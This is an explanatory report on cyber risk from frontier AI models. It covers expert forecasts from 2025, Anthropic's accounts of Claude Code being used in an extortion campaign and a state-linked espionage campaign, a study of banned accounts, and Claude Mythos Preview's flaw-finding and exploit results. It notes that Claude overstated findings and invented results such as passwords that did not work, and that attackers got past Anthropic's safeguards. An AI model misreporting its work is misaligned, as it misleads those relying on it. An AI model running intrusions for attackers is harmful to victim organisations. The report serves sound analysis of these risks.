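# Cyber risks from frontier AI models: the evidence so far and how it has changed expert expectations

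## How cyberattacks work and what experts disagreed about in 2025

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, disrupt it or take something from it without the owner's permission. Criminals do this for money and governments for espionage. Until recently, people did nearly all of the work themselves, using fairly rigid software tools. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have quickly changed that. In early 2025 AI mainly assisted human hackers, but by the autumn of 2026 it had run whole intrusions, in tests and against real organisations.

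Experts disagreed in 2025 about how much frontier AI models would help attackers, how soon, and how much harm would follow. Many wrote down their expectations, so readers can check them against what happened next. Doing so requires some vocabulary and an understanding of what an intrusion involves.

### The stages of an intrusion

Marlow Tools is an imaginary company that sells garden equipment to shops. It has a website for orders, a database of its customers' names and bank details, sixty employees with laptops, and a central server that checks passwords and controls who can open what. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked security experts to picture a similar network when forecasting what AI would be able to do.

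An intruder starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which software Marlow runs, who works there and which of its machines face the internet. The intruder may then get in by exploiting a flaw in the website's software, logging in with a stolen password, or phishing, which means sending an employee a convincing message with a harmful link. The trade news site TechInformed reported that software flaws were the most common way in, at 33%, in the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, with stolen credentials at 16% and phishing at 14%.

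Getting in may not give the intruder access to anything valuable. If the stolen password belongs to a warehouse clerk, for example, the intruder can see delivery slots but no bank details. The intruder then has to gain privileges, which means taking over an account with wider powers, ideally an administrator's. The intruder can then move through the network, from the clerk's laptop to the central server and on to the database, while trying to avoid notice and keep a way back in. Marlow loses money only after this, when the intruder copies the customer records, encrypts the order system and demands a ransom, or wipes the system.

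Researchers divide this sequence differently (Potter and colleagues count seven steps), but the intruder must usually succeed at several steps in a row. Each action also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its October update.

The flaw in Marlow's website is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should not allow. Writing an exploit can be much harder than finding the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not had time to fix. Once the maker publishes a fix, usually called a patch, Marlow still has to install it, and until then the old flaw is as useful to an intruder as a new one. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the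 University of California, Berkeley, puts the average delay for hospitals at 471 days (Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*).

An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and runs another, whereas a chatbot would only tell the intruder which command to try. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. The cleanest way to measure it is to give one group a model and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. A model can provide a lot of uplift without being able to act alone. For example, it could help a mediocre hacker get through Marlow's network in two days instead of two months, even if the hacker chose every step.

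### Tests, sightings and losses

Three kinds of evidence help show how much cyber risk frontier AI models pose: what a model can do in a test, what attackers have been seen doing, and what harm resulted. These can suggest different levels of risk, and people can easily mistake one kind for another.

A laboratory could test an agent by letting it attack a copy of Marlow's systems and recording how far it gets. Security researchers call this kind of simulated network, built to test attackers or defenders, a cyber range. If the agent reaches the database, the test shows that it can do so under those conditions. It doesn't show whether any criminal has access to the model, wants to use it or would get past an alert defender.

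Scores also depend heavily on the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. The report adds that good results on tests where the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to cases where it cannot. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. An agent may fail on a small obstacle that a human partner would clear in a minute, or the testers may not have found the set-up that brings out the model's full ability. Several outside groups have got more hacking ability out of a model than its developer's tests found before release.

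Evidence of real attackers using AI comes largely from AI companies, which can see what their customers do. In the 2025 update to the international report, these companies described state-linked and criminal groups using models to translate technical documents, analyse published flaws and write code for hacking tools. This evidence is valuable but incomplete, because each company sees only its own users. None of them can see an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). A rise in reported cases may partly reflect better detection. Reported use can also rise without any increase in ability, because more criminals have heard of the tools.

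Most people ultimately care about losses, which are the hardest to connect to AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a single year, but they judge AI's role in the growth of data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Marlow could lose millions to someone with an old stolen password and no AI, or lose nothing to a much more capable AI-assisted intruder because an employee spotted the strange login on the first evening.

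Experts in 2025 disagreed about four questions, which are best considered separately because the same person was often calm about one and worried about another.

### Can AI run an intrusion without a human?

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated hacking in a way that would give attackers an advantage over defenders. At the time, models could carry out only basic attacks by themselves, such as breaking into a highly insecure website.

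In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber defence, judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. It expected skilled attackers to automate parts of the work and stay in charge of the rest.

The sceptics interviewed that autumn for Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* made a similar argument. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security technologist and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described the results of early experiments in telling an AI to break into a network as "not zero, but they're not great", though he expected them to improve. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security firm ESET, thought a model that could do the whole job without a human giving it purpose was still far off. John Halstead, a research fellow at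 the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed to how varied the tasks in an attack are and how much independent action they need in unfamiliar surroundings. But he was talking about power grids and other critical infrastructure. He said an AI that broke into the best-protected systems would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). That claim would still stand if an agent broke into a firm like Marlow.

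Respondents to the survey by Potter and colleagues had somewhat higher expectations of AI. They rated eight attack activities on a six-point scale, where 1 meant that AI could already do the task alone, 2 meant within two years, 3 meant in three to five years and 6 meant never. The average was 2.3. They expected AI to manage phishing soonest, at 1.4, and working out how a complex program functions from the finished file alone last, at 2.7. Between 17 and 25 people answered each item, and the averages are only a rough guide because the scale's steps are uneven. Respondents also rated each activity separately, and were not asked to forecast when an agent would complete all of them in order on one network.

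A fairly small gain in reliability could turn an agent that mostly fails at multi-step intrusions into one that mostly succeeds, so it was risky to extrapolate from the failures of 2025. Suppose an intrusion at Marlow takes ten actions in a row. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time completes the whole sequence about 35% of the time. If it gets each action right 99% of the time, it completes the sequence about 90% of the time. This calculation is crude because real intruders can retry and take detours.

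The expert consensus had shifted by February 2026. Bengio and colleagues, a group of over 100 experts including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, wrote that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out on its own. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and got stuck on simple errors. The group knew of one real intrusion, reported in November 2025, in which AI had done 80–90% of the work and humans had stepped in at the critical decisions. It had seen no report of an attack that AI ran from start to finish.

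The laboratory failures were decent evidence about the models tested, but those models were already some months old when the group published. The absence of reports was weaker evidence, because incident reports seldom establish how much of an attack AI carried out. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", since attackers with less expertise were already using AI to find flaws and build exploits.

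### Can it find and exploit new flaws?

Sceptics and those who were alarmed disagreed least about AI's ability to find software flaws, because the evidence was already good. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found some real flaws that nobody had planted. Google's Big Sleep agent had also found a critical memory flaw in a widely used database program.

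Song was the most emphatic of the experts on this question. Song's team built CyberGym, a test in which an agent gets a description of a known flaw in real software and has to produce an input that triggers it. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 17.9% of the tasks. By November 2025, Song was reporting 67% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the increase came from allowing more attempts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But attackers can also make repeated attempts if these are cheap enough, and Song put the cost of discovering a zero-day at "a few dollars".

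The NCSC also thought it "highly likely" that AI would improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days by 2027. This judgment applied only to skilled attackers able to adapt models or build their own. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to these attackers.

It was still unclear how well AI could exploit the flaws it found. Potter and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2025 and concluded that AI could write simple exploits but could not yet chain several together, which attacks on well-defended systems tend to require. DARPA's contest did not settle the question because it rewarded finding and repairing flaws, while a real attacker would also have to exploit them.

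Schneier's comments on AI hacking in 2025 and 2026 were partly about different tasks, so they don't show the simple reversal sometimes attributed to him. In autumn 2025 he was lukewarm about AI's ability to break into whole networks. But he was already optimistic that year about using AI to find flaws, and imagined a future in which every compiler (the program that turns written code into software) looks for vulnerabilities and developers fix them before release. In April 2026 he called AI systems "superhumanly good" at finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities, while dismissing the publicity around a new Anthropic model as a "PR play", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026).

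### Does it help attackers more than defenders?

An intruder and Marlow can both use the same tool to find a security flaw in Marlow's website. So experts disagreed mainly about who would use the tool first and who could act faster on what it found.

In the survey by Potter and colleagues, respondents rated who would benefit from AI on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 100 (only defenders), with 50 meaning parity.

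| Time ahead | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 |

Most respondents expected attackers to gain more over the first two years, while about 29% expected defenders to gain more. Only 35 people answered, so each average has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points either way. The two-year average favoured attackers by well over that margin. The five-year average favoured them by less than the margin, so the survey provides little evidence that the experts as a group expected attackers to be ahead by 2030. The ten-year average was almost exactly even, but individual answers varied as much as they did for the two-year forecast, which looks more like disagreement than a shared expectation of balance.

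The sample is also a reason for caution. The team emailed the survey to colleagues and asked them to pass it on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished. About half of those who stated their experience had worked in cybersecurity for three years or less. Song wrote the survey with seven others, so it should not be treated as independent of Song's own warnings.

The reasons people gave are probably more informative than the averages. The most common reason was that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Potter and colleagues added that attackers can tolerate more errors. If an AI-written exploit fails, the attacker can try again, perhaps on another company, but if an AI-written patch fails, Marlow's order system goes down. That makes defenders slower to trust AI, and even a perfect patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Potter and colleagues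 had found no research on using AI to roll out patches. They also suggested that attackers and defenders searching the same software with the same kind of model might find different flaws, because the models' output is partly random, so Marlow's supplier could fix a hundred flaws and still miss the one an intruder found.

Policy researchers reached the same near-term conclusion. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a podcast that frontier models shift the balance towards attackers (Frazier and Withers, 2025, *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI*). The think tank had made the case at length that September in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). The report's acknowledgements thank Halstead, among others, so the camps were evidently reading each other's work.

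Some survey respondents pointed to defenders' advantages, including money, data from billions of encounters with attackers, and the chance of getting new models early. One argued that most attacks go after easy targets, such as unpatched software, careless settings and staff who click on links, and that AI can handle much of the routine work of protecting them, even for firms that could never afford a security team. If so, a company like Marlow might gain more from AI than a bank would.

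Schneier argued that finding flaws favours defence in the long run, because once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. He told Transformer that "the interim is kind of scary", but in the same interview he said, "I'm not worried." *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025), an essay published that October, was more tentative and labelled its scenarios as speculation. Schneier's view differs much less from the survey averages than it first appears. In both, attackers lead for a while and defenders then catch up, but the two differ on how bad the interval will be and who will come out ahead at the end.

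Some experts did not side with either attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders', considers how AI might alter each, and finds the field too varied for one overall answer. That seems right, since the balance differs between software companies, hospitals and intelligence agencies, but it is less help to someone deciding where to spend money next year. Into 2026, opinion still leaned towards a near-term advantage for attackers, both in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) and in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, in which 57% of respondents held that view.

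### How much will damage rise?

Halstead gave the clearest sceptical answer in the debate, arguing that cyberattacks have not historically done all that much damage "in the grand scheme of things". The costliest on record was probably NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of harm in 2017. It was a data-damaging worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself and encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. Other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

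The argument is a good corrective to talk of imminent catastrophe, but it has a clear weak point. The historical record describes attacks by people at a time when skilled attackers were scarce. It is a sound guide if AI only makes the same attacks somewhat cheaper to carry out, but not if AI removes that scarcity. Halstead addressed this by claiming that the capability bar was very high, so the calm about damage depended partly on Halstead's view of AI autonomy.

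Much of the total damage comes from rare events, so the usual measure is expected annual damage, the sum of possible yearly losses, each weighted by its probability. A hypothetical one-in-twenty chance of another NotPetya each year would add $500 million to that figure, and raising the chance to one in ten would add another $500 million. Most years would look the same in either case, so a few quiet years after 2025 would provide little evidence about whether the risk had doubled. A steady rise in ordinary fraud and ransomware, by contrast, would show up in the statistics fairly soon.

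The NCSC mainly expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving methods that criminals already used, as ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported in 2025. It expected organisations that failed to keep pace to be at greater risk than the rest.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected to the very idea of a base rate. She told Transformer that nobody had used systems like these in this way before, so there was no database to consult, and "we might feel safer than we are." Her warning about overconfidence is fair, but it offers no way to tell a large risk from a small one. Véliz, Halstead and Schneier did not give figures for how much losses would rise. Of the four questions, this was the one on which experts in 2025 made the fewest claims that anyone could later check.

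## Extortion and espionage run with Claude in 2025

Two cases from the second half of 2025 were the first serious test of these expectations. In both, attackers used Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, to break into real organisations. Most of the public information about both cases comes from Anthropic.

### One criminal and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation reached at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen records included patient information and bank details, and some came from a defence contractor. The criminal relied on the threat of exposure rather than encrypting victims' systems, the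 usual ransomware method.

The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the same report that some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not report any payments. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the damage from NotPetya. That total excludes cleanup costs and the harm to people whose medical records a criminal now held, which could easily be larger.

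The person set the goal and gave Claude Code a guide to their preferred methods. Claude Code then looked for organisations with weak defences, moved through their networks and sorted the stolen data. It also chose which data to steal, estimated from the victims' financial records how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. These last three tasks require little hacking skill, but one person would need a long time to read the files of 17 organisations.

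Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge, in an interview quoted by OODAloop, that one person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. This was a judgement, since nobody could observe the same criminal working without the model. The number of victims is also less certain than it appears. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations, where Anthropic had written "potentially affecting". Anthropic did not say how many organisations the criminal tried and failed to break into, so the success rate is unknown. The ransom notes Anthropic published were simulations made for illustration.

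### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

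The group succeeded in "a handful" of cases. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress under oath that December that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). If a handful means four or five, about one attempt in seven worked. That rate is hard to judge without a figure for similar campaigns run by people. But the successes were serious. Anthropic confirmed that the group had got into major technology companies and government agencies, and found signs that it had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

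The best-known figure from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests. The figure does not seem to be a share of time, because the person accounted for only about 3–5% of the working time in two examples from the report. In one, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

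The figure also covers only "tactical" work, which appears to exclude building the software that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called building this software the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive". Counting that effort would lower the model's share, by an amount that depends on how often the group could reuse the software.

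Klein and Graham both estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, though Graham called the estimate preliminary. It may largely restate the 10–20% figure for the human share of the work, since someone who does that share of a job and leaves the rest to a machine is doing the work of five to ten people.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. Anthropic said they made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". The full report suggests that each target counts as its own campaign, in which case they could have made more than a hundred such decisions in all.

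They also had to check the model's work, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors also make an intrusion easier to notice.

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from the extortion case, in which, it wrote, humans had been "very much still in the loop". Klein had told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. The two descriptions are compatible if "end-to-end" means that Claude had a part in every stage, but readers could easily have thought it meant that Claude worked alone.

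Some accounts of the campaign misstated its details. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets. Anthropic first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, was still using the old figure after the December hearing (Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*). Lee also described the targets as American, while Graham had spoken of foreign governments and global companies.

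### What security researchers objected to

Many security researchers were unimpressed, complaining mainly that Anthropic had published nothing defenders could use. Reports of this kind normally list indicators of compromise, which are digital traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report had none, and that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, complained that little of the information could be verified.

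Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs it had agreements with, and did not want to make them public. Graham repeated this to Congress, and said that the company had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, but only for defenders with such agreements, and it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the account. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on a different group that it thought was using language models and that is also believed to be linked to China. Volexity's report gives some independent support for the general pattern, but not for any of Anthropic's numbers.

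Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said readers could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary software could have done as well, or how often people had to step in. A month later, Graham testified that most attempts had failed and that the model often made things up. This added a little of the missing detail, but his testimony did not include the logs or examples of failures that Easterly had asked for.

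Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted Daniel Card, a security researcher, who called the affair "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests in the case. A report that its product can do the work of ten hackers also advertises the product, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic favours. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta published open-weight models.

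Some of the facts, however, don't fit the charge of a stunt well. Anthropic admitted that a hostile state's hackers had got past its safeguards and used its product against governments. It had taken up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detect them, and another ten days to find and ban their accounts. It also volunteered the facts that make the campaign look least impressive, including the invented results. The events very likely happened much as described, but the 80–90% figure is less certain because it depends on what Anthropic chose to count.

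Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time". He seems to have read the model's share of the work as a success rate. The model could do 90% of the work in an intrusion that failed, and in this campaign it often did something like that. Klein's account also suggests that the group got more out of the model because it had put far more engineering into its set-up than an ordinary user would.

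Beaumont also objected that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques, which defenders could already detect. Anthropic agreed about the techniques. It had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones. They disagreed about whether this mattered. For a bank that watches its network around the clock, an old technique may be no more dangerous when a machine uses it than when a person does. But a firm like Marlow has escaped many such attacks only because no skilled attacker thought it worth a week's work. At the hearing, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, similarly predicted that small businesses would start to face full-scale attacks. Card noted, however, that attackers already wreck badly defended organisations with simple scripts, and AI may add little against those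 victims.

It was odd for a Chinese state group to use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a group wanting secrecy would have built something in-house, and concluded that "they did want to be seen". Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers chose the American model because it was the best available. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and on targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours and took weekends off. These details fit a Chinese agency but would be fairly easy to fake, so the attribution depends mostly on technical evidence that Anthropic has kept private.

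### A year of banned accounts

Cases that a company publishes because they are remarkable are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, all at Anthropic, left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show what the user had been trying to do.

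For each account, they matched a summary of the activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use, which produced 13,873 observations in total. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the user appeared, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm had followed or could have. Because they added these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who wrote working malware could score fairly high without having attacked anyone. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders. It doesn't measure damage or predict whether an attack would work.

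Most users wanted help with preparation.

| What users sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a network after getting in | 6.5% |

The last row corresponds to the step at Marlow from the clerk's laptop to the central server. Only 54 accounts used Claude for that step. The espionage group was one of the few that did, so its campaign was far from typical of the cases Anthropic was catching.

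The result that drew the most attention was that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations. They also found that use had shifted towards work inside a victim's network. Requests for help identifying user accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and requests for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, and requests for help building tools fell by 12%.

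These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues described the concentration on the early stages of attacks as stable. Part of the explanation may be that many accounts were already close to a threshold and a modest rise in their scores moved them across it.

Better detection is probably another part of the explanation. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that it may have contributed, but argued that users were also asking for more work inside networks than before. But better detection could produce that pattern too. After the extortion case in August 2025, Anthropic began building a detector for that kind of activity, and after the espionage campaign it improved its detection of cyber misuse again. Both changes came around the start of the second half of the study or during it, so Anthropic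 would have caught more people working inside victims' networks even if their number had stayed the same. The study is decent evidence that some low-skilled users were trying riskier things with AI by early 2026, but weak evidence about how fast their number was growing.

Skill made surprisingly little difference to the range of techniques. The least skilled users drew on about 16 on average and the most skilled on about 20, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, reprinted at length in Davison (2026), *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that AI now does the technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of attackers without AI, and asking for help with a technique does not show that someone used it successfully against a company.

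Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. They concluded that the group stood out because it had built software to link the stages of an attack, the same software that Klein had called the hardest part. If so, a shortage of skilled people still held attackers back in late 2025, but at the stage of building the system. Once it was built, one operator could run it against many targets. This constraint may not have lasted long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported that anyone could now download software that did much of the same job, and that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

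The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out anyone using an open-weight model and probably many careful attackers, who are presumably harder to catch. If Saade is right about how a secretive state group would behave, the most capable attackers may be the most likely to be missing. The sample also can't show how common malicious use is among all of Claude's users, or how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people who broke into anything.

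### What this settled by early 2026

The two cases showed that models could do more for attackers than give advice, but left open whether AI could run an intrusion without a human. The espionage campaign fit the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that skilled attackers would automate parts of their work and stay in charge of the rest. It also fit, less closely, Schneier's lukewarm view of the early experiments, given how many of the 30 attempts failed. The passwords the model invented suggest that it needed its human supervisors. The approvals alone don't show this, because a state agency might insist on approving each break-in to a foreign government however good its tools were.

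The cases provided less evidence about AI's ability to find and exploit new flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude had found a weakness in one target and combined several steps into a working exploit, which goes a little beyond what Potter and colleagues thought AI could do in August 2025. But one example without technical details is weak evidence, and Anthropic did not report that the group had found a zero-day in widely used software.

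It was still unclear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Claude saved the attackers a great deal of labour, but because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled, the company could monitor them, ban them and warn their targets. Defenders would lose that advantage if the next group used an open-weight model of similar ability.

Anthropic's reports included almost nothing about damage. Anthropic reported no ransom payments in the first case and did not estimate the value of the stolen secrets in the second. Readers could therefore have kept their earlier forecasts of how much AI would add to annual losses, whether they expected billions of dollars or very little.

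## Claude Mythos Preview and the discovery of software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The announcement provided much better evidence about whether AI could find and exploit new flaws. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding flaws and building exploits. The claim about exploits has held up well, but the one about finding flaws is harder to assess because earlier models were already good at it.

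### From a flaw to a working exploit

Suppose a researcher discovers that Marlow's order form crashes when somebody enters a certain odd address. Security researchers call that address a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers a flaw and so proves it exists. The crash is a nuisance for Marlow, but to get the customer database, an attacker would need an exploit that turns the crash into control over the program. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach the flaw, not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

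A model can often find a flaw by reading a program's source code. To exploit the flaw, it must also work out how the program behaves while running, including where its code and data are in memory. Modern systems randomize those locations and isolate parts of the program, so an attacker may have to combine several flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploitation remains difficult even for human experts after decades of research. Searching for flaws tolerates more failed attempts, because many agents can search at once and only one needs to succeed.

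Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* noted that the difficulty of building exploits had always slowed attackers down. It held back the models of 2025 too. The CyberGym scores that Song reported that year were for triggering known flaws, so a model could do well without building an exploit. Even in early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest public model, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but in Anthropic's tests it almost never built a working exploit by itself.

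### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described about a month of testing at Anthropic. They gave the model a copy of a program on an isolated machine, asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. They ran many agents in parallel on different files, then had another agent check whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model almost always worked without human help after the first instruction.

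Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The model also found flaws in web applications, video software and the libraries that encrypt internet traffic. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems.

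Carlini and colleagues rated thousands of the flaws as high or critical in severity, but that count is partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic assumed the rest would hold up equally well. The 198 were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic sent what looked like the most severe flaws to human reviewers first.

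The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not the share of reports that were real. Most of the findings Anthropic described were errors in how a program handles memory. Nearly all of these were probably real, because software can confirm such errors automatically. When Anthropic sent 112 reports from the older Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, every one proved correct. No comparable tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check those as reliably.

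Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by the time of the announcement, so Anthropic could not safely describe the rest. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports. These let outsiders check later that Anthropic had the reports in April, but they are not evidence of the reports' quality.

The evidence on exploits was more striking. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The ratio of about 90 to 1 is imprecise because the older model succeeded only twice, but the difference is much too large to be luck. However, according to a footnote, the target was a stripped-down copy of part of Firefox without several of the browser's normal defences. The 181 successes also came from repeated attempts at the same set of flaws, so Anthropic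 had not found 181 different ways into people's browsers.

Other tests used fully defended software. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten separate, fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview's success rate was about one in 700, but an attacker who can make 7,000 attempts may need only one to work.

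On Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit nearly a dozen times. Potter and colleagues had written in August 2025 that AI could not yet do this, and their view was out of date within eight months. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. Its Linux exploits worked only for someone who already had an account on the machine. At Marlow, an intruder would have needed a password such as the warehouse clerk's to use them.

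Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. If other people without security training can do the same, this would be evidence against the NCSC's 2025 expectation that AI would help mainly skilled attackers to exploit zero-days. But this is an anecdote, and software engineers at a leading AI company are not typical beginners.

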